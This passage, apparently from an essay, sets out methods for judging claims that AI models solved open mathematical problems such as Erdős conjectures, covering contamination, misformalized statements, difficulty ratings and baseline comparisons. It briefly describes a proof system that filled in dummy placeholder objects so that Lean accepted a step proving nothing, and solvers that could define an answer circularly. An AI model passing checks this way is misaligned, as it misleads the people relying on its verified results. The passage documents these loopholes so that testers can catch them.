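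In a similar case, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, both experienced researchers, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced a short, elegant proof of a lower bound. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same bound, with exactly the same proof, nearly three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. It is therefore worth asking a model for known results on a problem, as well as for a solution.

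Testers should also read the log of the successful attempt to check whether the model looked up a solution. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs and confirmed that it had not opened the 2014 blog post while working on problem 659. A log doesn't show, however, whether the model saw a solution in training.

### A scale of overlap with earlier work

Tao describes contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme the model reproduces an existing solution, and at the other it combines known results in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. The different degrees have different consequences for the attribution claim:

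| Overlap with earlier work | Example | Consequence for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds and cites a published solution | GPT-5 on problem 339 | Evidence about search, not about proving |
| The model reproduces a published solution without its source | GPT-5 on Alon's bound | Newer training data could explain the whole success |
| The model closely adapts a published argument | GPT-5.2 Pro on problems 401, 728 and 729 | An older model might succeed if given the source |
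| The model combines known methods in a new way | Aletheia on problem 1051 | Good evidence of ability, but older models still need a trial |

The third row is the hardest to interpret. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the GPT-5.2 Pro results, stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments. The problems were still unsolved, so the existence claims hold. A tester could test attribution by giving the old and new models the earlier paper and asking both to solve the problem. If both succeed, the new model's advantage was probably in recalling or finding the right paper. If only the new one succeeds over repeated attempts, it is probably better at adapting the argument. The tester could do the same with the 1983 paper in which Bloom found the core ideas of the Cycle Double Cover proof.

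Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 used a classical idea, but Feng and colleagues could find no human argument that had obviously inspired it. Nearly all mathematical research builds on known methods, so this is about as much independence as one can reasonably expect. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Experts may also disagree, as they did about credit for OpenAI's August 2026 results.

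Repeated successes can help to show whether a model memorised a proof. GPT-6 Astra proved problem 126 four times and disproved problem 74 six times, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom believe that each set contains three distinct arguments. A model that had memorised a single proof would probably have repeated it. Repeating one argument is weaker evidence that the model memorised it, since a model could easily find the same original argument twice.

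### Comparing the statement solved with the statement meant

Of the 63 technically correct answers in the Aletheia run, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Most of these errors came from ambiguous technical terms. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but Feng and colleagues hadn't given them to the agent, so it often used another valid meaning, and the resulting problem was often trivial.

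A misformalization is a formal statement that differs from the problem the mathematician meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's library of Lean statements, sorts these errors into three levels by where they arise.

At the first level, the original text is clear, but the person or program that wrote the Lean code translated it incorrectly. Problem 507 concerns the smallest triangle formed by a set of points. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) found that the Lean version used signed areas and allowed the corners of a triangle to coincide. A triangle with two identical corners has area zero, so a proof about that version would establish nothing about the intended minimum.

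At the second level, the original text is accurate but leaves out a condition that experts take for granted. Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k−2)th power of any prime. Some polynomials take only values divisible by, for example, 2^(k−2), so the answer for them is trivially no. After several attempts to write the problem in Lean, people added a condition that excludes such polynomials.

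At the third level, the source itself is wrong. Bloom's site accurately copied problem 75 from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated the problem there, though he stated it correctly in two other papers. Aletheia correctly solved the wrong version, and Feng and colleagues learned of the mistake only when they consulted outside experts. Testers should compare a problem's statement with everything its author wrote about the problem.

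The library's contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations by the time of the paper, at least 83% of which were first-level errors. They run automated provers on the library and inspect the results by hand, which mostly turns up faulty statements. So when a model suddenly solves a statement open for decades, a mistake in the statement is one of the first things to look for.

#### Weaker readings and partial answers

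Even a well-written problem may have several reasonable readings, and whether it counts as solved can depend on which one is used. Adamczewski and Bloom give examples from the nine Erdős statements that Tsoukalas and colleagues' system resolved. Part (i) of problem 741 uses the word "density", which roughly means the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. If that share doesn't approach a single value as one counts higher, mathematicians can use its upper or lower limiting value instead. The system disproved the version with exact density and proved the version with upper density, while the version with lower density remains open.

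The system settled two of the three parts of problem 12. On problem 138, it resolved only a variant that Erdős had also posed. Both problems remained open, and Bloom chose the main question of problem 138 for FrontierMath Erdős. But solving a variant can be a stronger result than solving the original. On problem 26, the system disproved a weaker conjecture than the original, and so disproved the original as well.

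These distinctions can make one model wrongly appear better than another. If an old model worked on the lower-density version of problem 741 and a new one on the upper-density version, the new model's success would be no evidence that it was better. Both models should get the same problem statement, and the report should name the part or variant each one solved.

#### Why a loophole helps every model

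A loophole removes the difficulty that made the problem a useful test. If a statement is true for a trivial reason, an old model and a new one may both be nearly certain to prove it, but the new model will get the credit if nobody has tried the old one.

A good way to find loopholes is to run an older prover that needs little compute on every statement before the main test. If the prover solves a problem, an expert should read the proof and check the statement. The testers shouldn't delete every problem the old prover solves, because some solutions will be legitimate, and deleting those problems would bias the comparison against the old model.

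It also helps if someone outside the laboratory wrote the formal statement before the proof existed. The Jacobian conjecture was already in the Formal Conjectures library when the counterexample appeared, so people could check the counterexample against a statement that nobody had written to fit it. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also used the library's statement, with only technical changes. The proof covers a fluid subject to an outside force and establishes two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem, so it does not answer every version of the question.

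Problems that ask for a number or formula need an extra check. If the solver can fill in the answer, it may define the answer as "the largest possible value" and then prove that that value equals itself. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* avoids this by fixing the proposed answer in advance or by requiring an object that meets stated mathematical conditions.

Definitions inside a proof can also be empty. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for translating written proofs into Lean, describes an attempt to translate the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The proof needed number theory that Lean's library lacked, so the system created a dummy object with placeholder values. Lean accepted this part, although it proved nothing about the real objects. The system never reached the final theorem, because the later geometric steps needed those objects. A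 Lean-checked lemma is therefore weak evidence of progress until someone has checked its definitions.

Testers can lower these risks by choosing problems with simple definitions. *OEIS Open* argues that conjectures about integer sequences are relatively safe, because most involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. But many of those conjectures may be of little interest to mathematicians.

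### Training cutoffs and web access

A problem that was open when it was added to a benchmark may have a published solution by the time a later model is trained. All 68 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures were open in August 2026. By 29 October, 17 of them had solutions, many from OpenAI's release that month, according to Epoch AI. None of the models Epoch AI had evaluated by then had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, so none could have learned the solutions from published text.

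Later models may have trained on published solutions to some of the conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing every conjecture solved before a model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. Suppose a new model with a November 2026 cutoff solves 15 of the 68 conjectures, including 11 of the 17 with published solutions, and an older model with a June cutoff solves four, including two of the 17. On the full list, the new model solves 22% and the older model 6%. On the 51 conjectures that were still open on 29 October, the new model solves four and the older model two, or about 8% and 4%.

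Less obviously, the filter can bias the comparison against the older model. If that model's own proofs were among the first solutions, the filter removes its successes and keeps its failures. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in its official run, so both would drop out of any comparison with a model trained after those proofs appeared. Astra's score from that run on the remaining conjectures would necessarily be zero. Anyone making the comparison should at least run Astra again on those conjectures, although the selection would still favour the newer model. Keeping proofs private until both models have attempted the problems would be better.

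The relevant date is when a solution first became available to the people training the model, which may be before Bloom marked the problem as solved. Someone may have posted the main idea on a forum weeks earlier. A laboratory could also train a new model on unpublished proofs from its previous model. The published training cutoff wouldn't reveal this, so outsiders need the laboratory to say whether it did this.

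Web access during a rerun has the same effect as a late cutoff. If a tester runs an old model in December 2026 on a problem solved in October and lets it browse the internet, it can read the solution. This biases the comparison in favour of the old model and may hide a real improvement in the new one. An offline library that includes the new proof causes the same problem.

The safest approach is to run both models without network access and give them the same library of papers, all dated before the first solution. If the models need web access, the tester should log every page they open and discard any attempt that reached the solution or a discussion of it. Neither precaution removes what the newer model learned from papers published between the two training cutoffs, including partial results. Testers can add those papers to the shared library, so that the older model at least has access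 to what the newer one may have learned in training.

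## Judging how hard the problem was

After confirming that a problem was open and that the model solved the intended version, testers still have to judge how hard it was. "Hard" can mean that many experts had tried the problem and failed, that solving it took a new idea, or that existing models rarely solve it. The claim that the new model explains the result depends on how often existing models solve the problem. If last year's model would succeed half the time with the same budget and help, the new model's success is weak evidence of progress, however many mathematicians had failed before. Expert effort and new ideas are still worth recording because they may help predict what an older model would do, but they often predict it badly.

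### How the three meanings come apart

Experts had long studied the unit distance conjecture. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an internal model had disproved it, the company cited a 2005 book that calls it "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry", and mentioned a prize Erdős had offered. But Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* describes one expert who thought publicly available models could have found the solution, and a researcher who posted on X that he had reproduced it with one. This was not a clean test, because the conjecture was already known to be false and the model may have had access to the published proof. Even so, the reported reproduction bears more directly than the book or the prize on whether the new model explains the result.

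Problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Liam Price got a proof from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who had proved a related conjecture of Erdős in his doctoral thesis, had got stuck on this one. Tao says that everyone who worked on it began with the same standard sequence of moves, while the model used a formula well known in related areas. The idea was new for this kind of problem, but it came from a model that anyone could pay to use. Price was trying Erdős problems more or less at random, so his success with a single prompt can't be used to estimate the model's solve rate.

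A problem can also be manageable for a person but out of reach for a model. None of the four systems solved Larry Guth's geometry problem in First Proof, which took him about two weeks of part-time work. Difficulty for a model also depends on the field. Bloom told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at some types of mathematics than others, and that as far as he knows it "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory". A routine question in category theory might be harder for a model than a famous question about graphs.

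FrontierMath Erdős probably provides the best evidence of how far expert judgment and difficulty for models can differ, because Bloom chose all 68 conjectures by the same standard. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra resolved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, once for only $47, and problem 571 in one of three. It never resolved 63 of the conjectures, despite making two to five complete attempts at 56 of those.

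### How much experts had tried

An old problem may have had few attempts. OpenAI's stated standard for its ten problems of August 2026 was no progress on the main result for at least a decade. A problem that nobody had worked on in that time would also meet that standard.

Bloom has criticised the use of his own website as a benchmark, partly because people had put very different amounts of work into the problems on it. He collected as many of Erdős's questions as he could, whether or not anyone had worked on them. Mathematicians had forgotten many of the obscure ones that AI solved with standard techniques, until the site made them popular again. Quanta Magazine quotes him as hoping that modern techniques would solve the more obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

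That had started to happen before the rush of AI solutions. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, though some of these changes only recorded older proofs. When language models became good at applying standard methods, obscure problems were the easiest left for them to solve. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives problem 728 as an example of a minor open problem that was solved with known methods. The lack of an earlier proof mostly showed that few people had looked for one. The same is probably true of many conjectures in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

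Published partial results are better evidence of a problem's difficulty than its age is. The unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183 had each been the subject of many papers before AI resolved them. But mathematicians rarely publish their failures, so people may have worked hard on a problem even if there are few papers about it.

One advantage of prizes is that Erdős set them before anyone knew the solutions. They ranged from $10 to thousands of dollars and reflected his view of a problem's importance or difficulty. Bloom's view sometimes differs, and for FrontierMath Erdős he chose many problems with no prize and left out some with large ones.

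The number of specialists who tried a problem can be a misleading guide to its difficulty if they all tried the same thing. If ten people each had an independent 20% chance of solving it, the chance that all ten would fail would be about 11%, so ten failures would suggest that the problem was harder than that. If all ten began with the same wrong move, as seems to have happened with problem 1196, their failures are little more evidence of difficulty than a single failure. Testers should therefore ask specialists which approaches people have tried, as well as how many people tried them.

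### How FrontierMath: Open Problems grades its problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. It is separate from FrontierMath Erdős and doesn't use Lean. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Epoch AI places each problem in one of four tiers:

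| Tier | What a problem needs |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | Someone posed it at least ten years ago, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it has connections to broader questions |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were of this calibre |
| Major Advance | The typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution |
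| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know, and the solution could be one of the year's best results |

Epoch AI's tiers rank problems by how significant a solution would be. When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one to avoid downgrading a problem after someone had solved it. Only the definition of Moderately Interesting mentions how many people have tried a problem, and none of the definitions covers how well a model is likely to do. A Breakthrough problem could therefore turn out to have a short solution that an older model would find.

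Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced a pilot version with 14 problems, also reports contributors' estimates of how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, which ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. Contributors also estimated how long the mathematician best able to solve the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. They generally stressed that these guesses might be no better than noise, but Epoch AI believes that such a wide range carries at least a little information. It seems reasonable to use the guesses to distinguish weeks from years, but not three weeks from two months.

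Some of the problems may be unsolvable because they ask for an object that doesn't exist or one too large for the program to check. Epoch AI wanted contributors to be at least 80% confident that each problem was solvable as stated, but contributors were often very unsure and gave figures between 50% and 80%. Epoch AI estimates that very likely at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable. In a collection of 50, that would mean between 5 and 20 unsolvable problems, so a model that solved ten would have solved between 22% and 33% of the solvable ones. If an old and a new model both fail on a particular problem, it may be because the problem has no solution that the program could check.

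The pilot announcement also lists, in advance, circumstances that would make a solution less impressive. Most of the solution might already have been in a little-known result, a person might have supplied the main concept, or a company might have used a month of supercomputer time on a search. Any laboratory could write such a list before a run, when it doesn't yet know which caveats will apply to its results.

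Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, so the collection gives no score for comparing models. A problem's tier can't replace that comparison. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first AI solution, to a problem in the Moderately Interesting tier, but several other models could also solve it at least some of the time.

### Short proofs and hindsight

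The Erdős–Sós conjecture, number 548 on Bloom's site, dates from 1962. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture gives the number of edges that forces a graph to contain every tree of a given size. For example, a graph with 1,000 vertices should contain every tree with 10 vertices if it has more than 4,000 edges. An easy argument proves this for more than 8,000 edges, and mathematicians spent over sixty years trying to close the remaining factor-of-two gap.

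What people wrote before the solution suggests that they found the problem hard. *Number of edges to force all trees*, a page in Fan Chung's collection of Erdős problems on graphs, calls it "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory". *The Erdős–Sós Theorem* (2026) cites about two dozen papers on the conjecture and its variants. Frederickson's *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings* (2026) mentions an elaborate proof for large trees that four mathematicians announced in 2015 but never shared publicly.

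Specialists were still making progress on the Erdős–Sós conjecture in the summer of 2026. Two companion papers, *The Erdős-Sós conjecture in dense graphs* (2026) and *The extremal cases of the Erdős–Sós conjecture* (2026), proved important cases without AI. Both were nearly final by June but came out only after GPT-6 Astra had proved the whole conjecture.

Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It counts pairs consisting of an ordering of the vertices and an edge from the first vertex to a later one. A graph with n vertices and m edges has 2m(n − 1)! such pairs. If the graph does not contain a given tree with k vertices, then by induction there are at most (k − 2)n! of them, so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. Any graph with more edges than that must therefore contain the tree.

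The problem may have been hard even though this argument is easy to follow, because finding a proof is a different task from checking one. One problem in Epoch AI's collection asks for a polynomial with a particular set of symmetries. A computer can quickly check any candidate, but no known technique can find one that works. Astra failed in two of its three attempts at Erdős–Sós, and the successful attempt took 20 hours and $363, which was over the benchmark's limit. It also succeeded in one of three attempts at problem 571, whose proof Bloom considers the most difficult of Astra's five. These results give no sign that easier-to-read proofs are easier for a model to find, though three attempts at each problem are very few.

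A short proof can also contain a new idea. Frederickson cites eight papers that had explained, simplified or extended Astra's method by September 2026. Two of the extensions proved stronger conjectures, one about graphs whose edges have directions and one about hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices. Two groups of mathematicians proved the directed version, independently of each other and of Astra. People extended the method within weeks of learning it, although specialists had missed it for decades.

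A benchmark like FrontierMath Erdős would tend to produce short proofs in any case. A model has to write a complete Lean proof on a limited budget, so it is more likely to succeed on problems that have short solutions. The length of the successful proofs partly reflects this selection.

#### Why people missed the cycle double cover proof

The Cycle Double Cover Conjecture seems to have needed fewer new ideas. It says that in any network without a bridge (an edge that is the only link between two parts), one can choose loops so that every edge lies on exactly two of them. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is less than three pages long. The proof reduces the problem to networks in which three edges meet at every vertex, then uses a result from the 1970s to label each edge with three bits, not all zero, so that the labels at each vertex cancel out. The natural way to turn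 these labels into loops works around each vertex, but it may give the two ends of an edge different loops. The rest of the proof shows that a system of linear equations always has a solution that makes the two ends match.

Noga Alon of Princeton, a leading figure in the field, said the conjecture had received considerable attention and the proof was surprisingly short. Bloom thinks someone could have found the proof in the 1980s. In comments quoted by The Decoder, he suggests that a person might have tried the natural labelling, seen it fail and given up, while the model kept trying small variations.

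Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American, in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so its perceived difficulty can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A famous problem may therefore have many old attempts but very few recent ones. Testers should ask when the last serious attempt took place and whether useful techniques have appeared since.

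None of this shows that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was necessary. OpenAI told the model to assume that a complete proof existed, not to answer that the problem was open, and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. An older model with the same prompt and 64 subagents might also have succeeded. Testers could also try both models on stronger conjectures that are still open, where hindsight can't bias anyone's view of how hard the problems are. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026), an exposition of the result, lists several, including the conjecture that five collections of loops are always enough, where the new proof uses eight.

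#### Judging whether an idea was new

Whether a solution needs a new idea usually becomes clear only afterwards, if at all. Epoch AI says it can't know in advance which of its open problems will require new theory. Bloom, in Epoch AI's collection of comments from the editorial board, proposes asking whether the methods are new or a synthesis of existing ones, whether they solve other problems, and whether they change how people understand the area. Astra's proof of Erdős–Sós has done well so far on the second test, solving other problems. Bloom adds that a solution's importance may take years or decades to become clear, so testers should report any early verdict as provisional.

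### What failures by earlier models show

Solve rates are the most direct evidence of how hard a problem is for models, but most problems have had very few attempts. When Epoch AI first ran FrontierMath Erdős, the four models other than Astra each got one attempt at Erdős–Sós, and all four failed. If each had a one-in-three chance of solving it, the rate observed for Astra, all four would still fail about 20% of the time.

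Models sometimes fail because they give up early. In its pilot, Epoch AI gave the open problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think through their ordinary web apps. The models sometimes recognised that a problem was open and stopped trying. They could generally solve "warm-up" versions with known solutions, which showed that they understood the instructions and knew the subject. Testers should include warm-ups whenever they record a baseline model's failures, since a model that also fails the warm-ups may have misunderstood the task.

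### Ratings made before the run

Testers should ask experts for ratings before any model attempts the problem, because it is difficult to forget a short proof after reading it. Five specialists per problem should be enough to show whether they disagree. They should work separately, without knowing which models will run or whether anyone has claimed a solution. The testers then store the answers with the registered problem list. Four questions cover most of what is useful:

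| Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| How many people have made serious attempts, when was the latest, and what did they try? | A number, a year and a short description |
| How long would the best-placed mathematician need for a 50% chance of solving it? | Days, weeks, months or years |
| How likely is it that known methods are enough? | A percentage |
| How likely is the baseline model to solve it within the budget? | A percentage |

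The question about the baseline model matters most for attribution, and testers can check the answers against that model's actual results. Many specialists will have little idea how capable the model is, so it helps to show them a few of its past solutions and failures in their field.

Once a laboratory has announced a solution, it will be hard to find specialists who haven't heard of it. The best substitute for their judgment is what people wrote about the problem before the announcement, in surveys, prize lists and pages like Chung's. These are better evidence of difficulty than anything an expert says after reading the proof, though they tend to cover only well-known problems.

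#### Placebo problems

Testers can check the ratings with placebo problems, which someone has already solved without publishing the solution. Specialists and models receive these mixed with the open problems, in the same form, and aren't told which are which. First Proof's problems would have been suitable until their solutions appeared. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple of problems in the first batch had been open for years before their authors solved them. Whoever solved a placebo problem should record how long it took and which ideas it needed.

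Suppose a list contains 20 open problems and 10 placebo problems, and that five of the placebo problems took their authors a few days and the other five took months. If the specialists don't rate the problems that took months as harder than those that took days, their ratings of the open problems deserve little weight. If they do, but the baseline model solves three from each group, the specialists can judge difficulty for people but probably not for models. Ten placebo problems would expose a large error in the ratings, but are too few to measure their accuracy precisely.

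Placebo problems can also show whether a model gives up because of a problem's reputation. The tester presents the same placebo problem as a routine lemma in some attempts and as a famous open conjecture in others. If the older model succeeds much more often with the lemma, its failures on real open problems may be partly due to the wording.

Placebo problems all have solutions, usually short ones, while an open problem may have none. Models will therefore probably do better on them than on open problems with the same ratings.

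#### Reporting disagreement

Suppose five specialists estimate that a problem would take one week, three weeks, two months, one year and five years. The average is about 15 months, but most of that comes from the five-year estimate. The median is two months. The report should give the median and all five answers, because such a wide spread means that the problem's difficulty is very uncertain.

Testers also need to set a rule before the run for how difficult they may call the problem. A cautious rule is to use the lowest category that at least two specialists chose. Here that is "weeks", even though two of the five chose "years". This follows Epoch AI's practice of choosing the lower tier when in doubt, and requiring two specialists prevents one careless answer from setting the rating.

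Specialists may change their minds about a problem's difficulty once they have seen a solution, so the report should print their new ratings beside the original ones. If all five specialists expected the problem to take years of work and the baseline model then solves it in two out of five attempts, the report should keep their ratings but count the problem as one that older models can solve when deciding what explains the result.

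## Running earlier models on the same problems

Testers can run an earlier model to find out how often it solves a problem, which specialists could otherwise only guess. They need to give it the same problems as the new model, a comparable budget and a set-up in which it can work.

### Which models to run

The first baseline should be the laboratory's previous model, because readers usually take an announcement as a measure of progress since that model. For GPT-6 Astra, that is GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol solves the problem at a similar rate, the result is still a discovery, but OpenAI didn't need Astra to make it.

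The second should be the best public model from a rival developer. On a general index of AI capabilities, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put Astra at 166 in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. A test that used only Sol would have left out Fable 5.1, the stronger baseline. Testers should choose the rival by its mathematical results where they can, since general rankings also reflect other skills. Astra, for example, led on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

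Even mathematical scores may favour a laboratory that has seen the problems. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath benchmark and holds many of its solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked whether this had helped GPT-5.4 Pro. On the first three of the benchmark's four difficulty tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the problems OpenAI hasn't seen are still the safer basis for choosing a rival model.

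The third baseline is an earlier checkpoint of the new model, a copy saved partway through training. It usually shares the new model's design and much of its training data, so the comparison can show what the later training added. Only the laboratory can run the checkpoint, and an unfinished model may fail because it can't yet use the tools properly.

Testers should run baselines soon, because companies withdraw old models. When Epoch AI looked for the first model able to solve the problem in *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Google had already withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, so that model is missing from the comparison and would now be hard to add. The exact version also matters, because Adamczewski and Bloom tested a pre-release version of Astra, which may differ from the one customers can use.

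### Why the baseline needs the whole list

Suppose two equally good models each have a 10% chance of solving each problem on a list of 100. The new model runs first and solves about ten. If the testers give the old model only those ten problems, it will solve about one, and the new model will look ten times as good. On the full list, the old model would also have solved about ten, most of them different. The bias is smaller when the new model solves the same problems every time, but testers can't tell from one success whether it does.

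Running an old model on the whole list of problems is expensive. On FrontierMath Erdős, 68 attempts at $300 each cost up to $20,400 per model, and nearly all of that money goes to failed attempts. A cheaper design is to run the old model on every problem the new one solved and on a random sample of the rest. Suppose the new model solved 5 of 100 problems. The testers run the old model on those 5 and on 19 of the other 95, so each success in the sample counts as five. If the old model solves 2 of the 5 and 1 of the 19, its estimated score on the full list is 2 + 5 = 7. This estimate is very noisy because it depends heavily on one success, but it isn't biased towards the new model.

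When there is only one announced solution and no list, the testers should rerun the new model on that problem alongside the baselines and exclude the original success from the count. That success is the reason for the test, so counting it would bias the comparison toward the new model.

### What counts as equal effort

An equal budget can mean the same money, the same number of tokens or the same working time. Testers can also run each model at its best setting, regardless of budget. The choice among these rules slightly changes what the comparison measures.

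Giving each model the same amount of money suits someone deciding which model to pay for, but companies set their own prices, so a price cut would change the result even if the model stayed the same. Giving each model the same number of tokens comes closer to equalizing the amount of reasoning, although companies divide text into tokens differently and a larger model does more computation per token. With equal working time, how much each model can do depends on the speed of the company's servers and the number of helper agents running in parallel. Running each model at its best settings avoids handicapping any of them, but one company's "max" may use far more computation than another's "xhigh".

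Whether the models get equal numbers of attempts or equal budgets can change which one does better. Suppose the old model costs $150 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while the new one costs $300 and succeeds 30% of the time. The new model does better if each gets one attempt. But if each gets $300, the old model can make two attempts, and its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, compared with 30% for the new model.

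A similar problem affects the comparison between Google DeepMind's full proof-search system and its simplest version. Both resolved all nine Erdős statements in the rerun, but the simplest version cost more on the hardest ones, according to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. With a spending limit between the two costs, only the full system would have resolved all nine. Reports should therefore list the cost of each success next to the score.

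A cautious test gives the earlier model at least the money, tokens and time that the new model used when it succeeded. If the earlier model still fails, too small a budget is unlikely to be the reason. If it succeeds only with far more than the new model used, the new model may be more efficient, which is a weaker claim than that it can solve a problem the earlier one can't.

### The first FrontierMath Erdős scores

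Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours:

| Model | Resolved | Cost and working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 of 68 | Problem 74: $218, 15 hours; problem 126: $247, 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | No resolutions |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | No resolutions |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | No resolutions |
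| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | No resolutions |

Problem 74 concerns infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite. In such a graph, one can remove a few edges from any finite part and then colour its vertices with two colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however few edges one had to remove. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the number of edges one must remove grows slowly enough with the size of the part.

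Problem 126 is about how many different primes divide at least one of the pairwise sums of a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that this number grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős wanted a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

A larger budget doesn't explain Astra's lead over Sol. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so at Sol's prices Astra's two successful attempts would have cost about $110 to $140 each. Sol had $300 for each of the same two conjectures, enough for at least twice as many tokens, and resolved neither.

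Other limits would have given Astra a different score from the same run:

| Limit on each attempt | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| $200 at each model's own prices | 0 | 0 |
| $300 at each model's own prices (the official rule) | 2 | 0 |
| About as many tokens as Sol gets for $300 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 hours of working time | 0 | 0 |

The rows for $200 and 12 hours show recorded attempts cut short after the fact, and Astra might have worked faster if it had known about the tighter limit. In additional attempts, it solved both problems in under ten hours. But a benchmark with a 12-hour limit could easily have produced a five-way tie.

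The 17 conjectures that people or AI systems had solved by 29 October 2026 can't simply be added to the models' scores. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page groups solutions by whether they came from official runs, additional attempts or outside Epoch AI. Outside solutions didn't have to meet the $300 limit and weren't part of a run in which every model attempted every conjecture.

#### The price error

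The third success in the equal-token row happened only because Adamczewski and Bloom had priced Astra's usage at Sol's rates, which allowed each attempt to cost up to $572.

That success was on problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it need not be. The attempt took 27 hours. Its actual cost of $405 kept it out of the official score, but the disproof is as valid as the other two results.

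Adamczewski and Bloom argue that attempts that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with the smaller one, so the correction affects only problem 1. This assumes Astra would have worked the same way if its budget tool had shown the true amount left, and they acknowledge that it might not have.

With the true figure, Astra might have started writing its disproof of problem 1 earlier and finished in time. But it might also have rushed problem 74 or 126 and failed, so nobody can recover the correct score from the logs.

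The error also makes the cost of the run unclear. Epoch AI estimates it at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at the intended $300 each. But if 65 attempts cost between $545 and $572 each, as the corrected figures imply, the total was about $36,000 to $38,000. The published estimate of $10,000 per resolution is reasonable for the run as designed but understates what Astra's run actually cost.

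The run is a cleaner comparison when measured in tokens. It metered both OpenAI models the same way and showed each its usage in the same units, so the score of three to nothing needs no correction. Testers who don't yet know a model's prices can avoid the problem by setting a limit in tokens and converting it to money later.

### When every baseline scores zero

The four zeros on FrontierMath Erdős hide large differences between models. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, GPT-5.5 about 75%, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 less than 10%. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero on the Erdős conjectures, and Opus 4.5 very probably would have too, so the list can't distinguish a model that solves most of FrontierMath's hardest problems from one that fails nearly all of them.

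A model that resolves none of the problems may still have some ability to resolve them. If it had a 1% chance on each of 68 conjectures, it would have about a 50% chance of resolving none. Adamczewski and Bloom call the ability to resolve such problems new because only the newest model showed it. That is a fair description of this run, but the zeros don't show whether the other models were close to a first success or far from one.

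A list of problems can also be too easy. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, where models attempted conjectures from recent preprints, reviewers saw many straightforward counterexamples. For one conjecture in number theory, the model offered the trivial group, which has only one element, and for another conjecture it offered a single-vertex graph, which it labelled a "literal counterexample". Almost any baseline could find these, so including such conjectures would raise every model's score and make two models look more alike than they are.

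Testers comparing model generations should include some problems of intermediate difficulty, which the old model solves perhaps a fifth of the time. They can find such problems by running the old model on a separate pilot list, then drawing new problems from the fields and problem types where it sometimes succeeds. If they instead reuse the individual problems it solved in the pilot, they will overestimate its ability, just as choosing problems the new model has solved overestimates the new model's ability.

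### Positive controls

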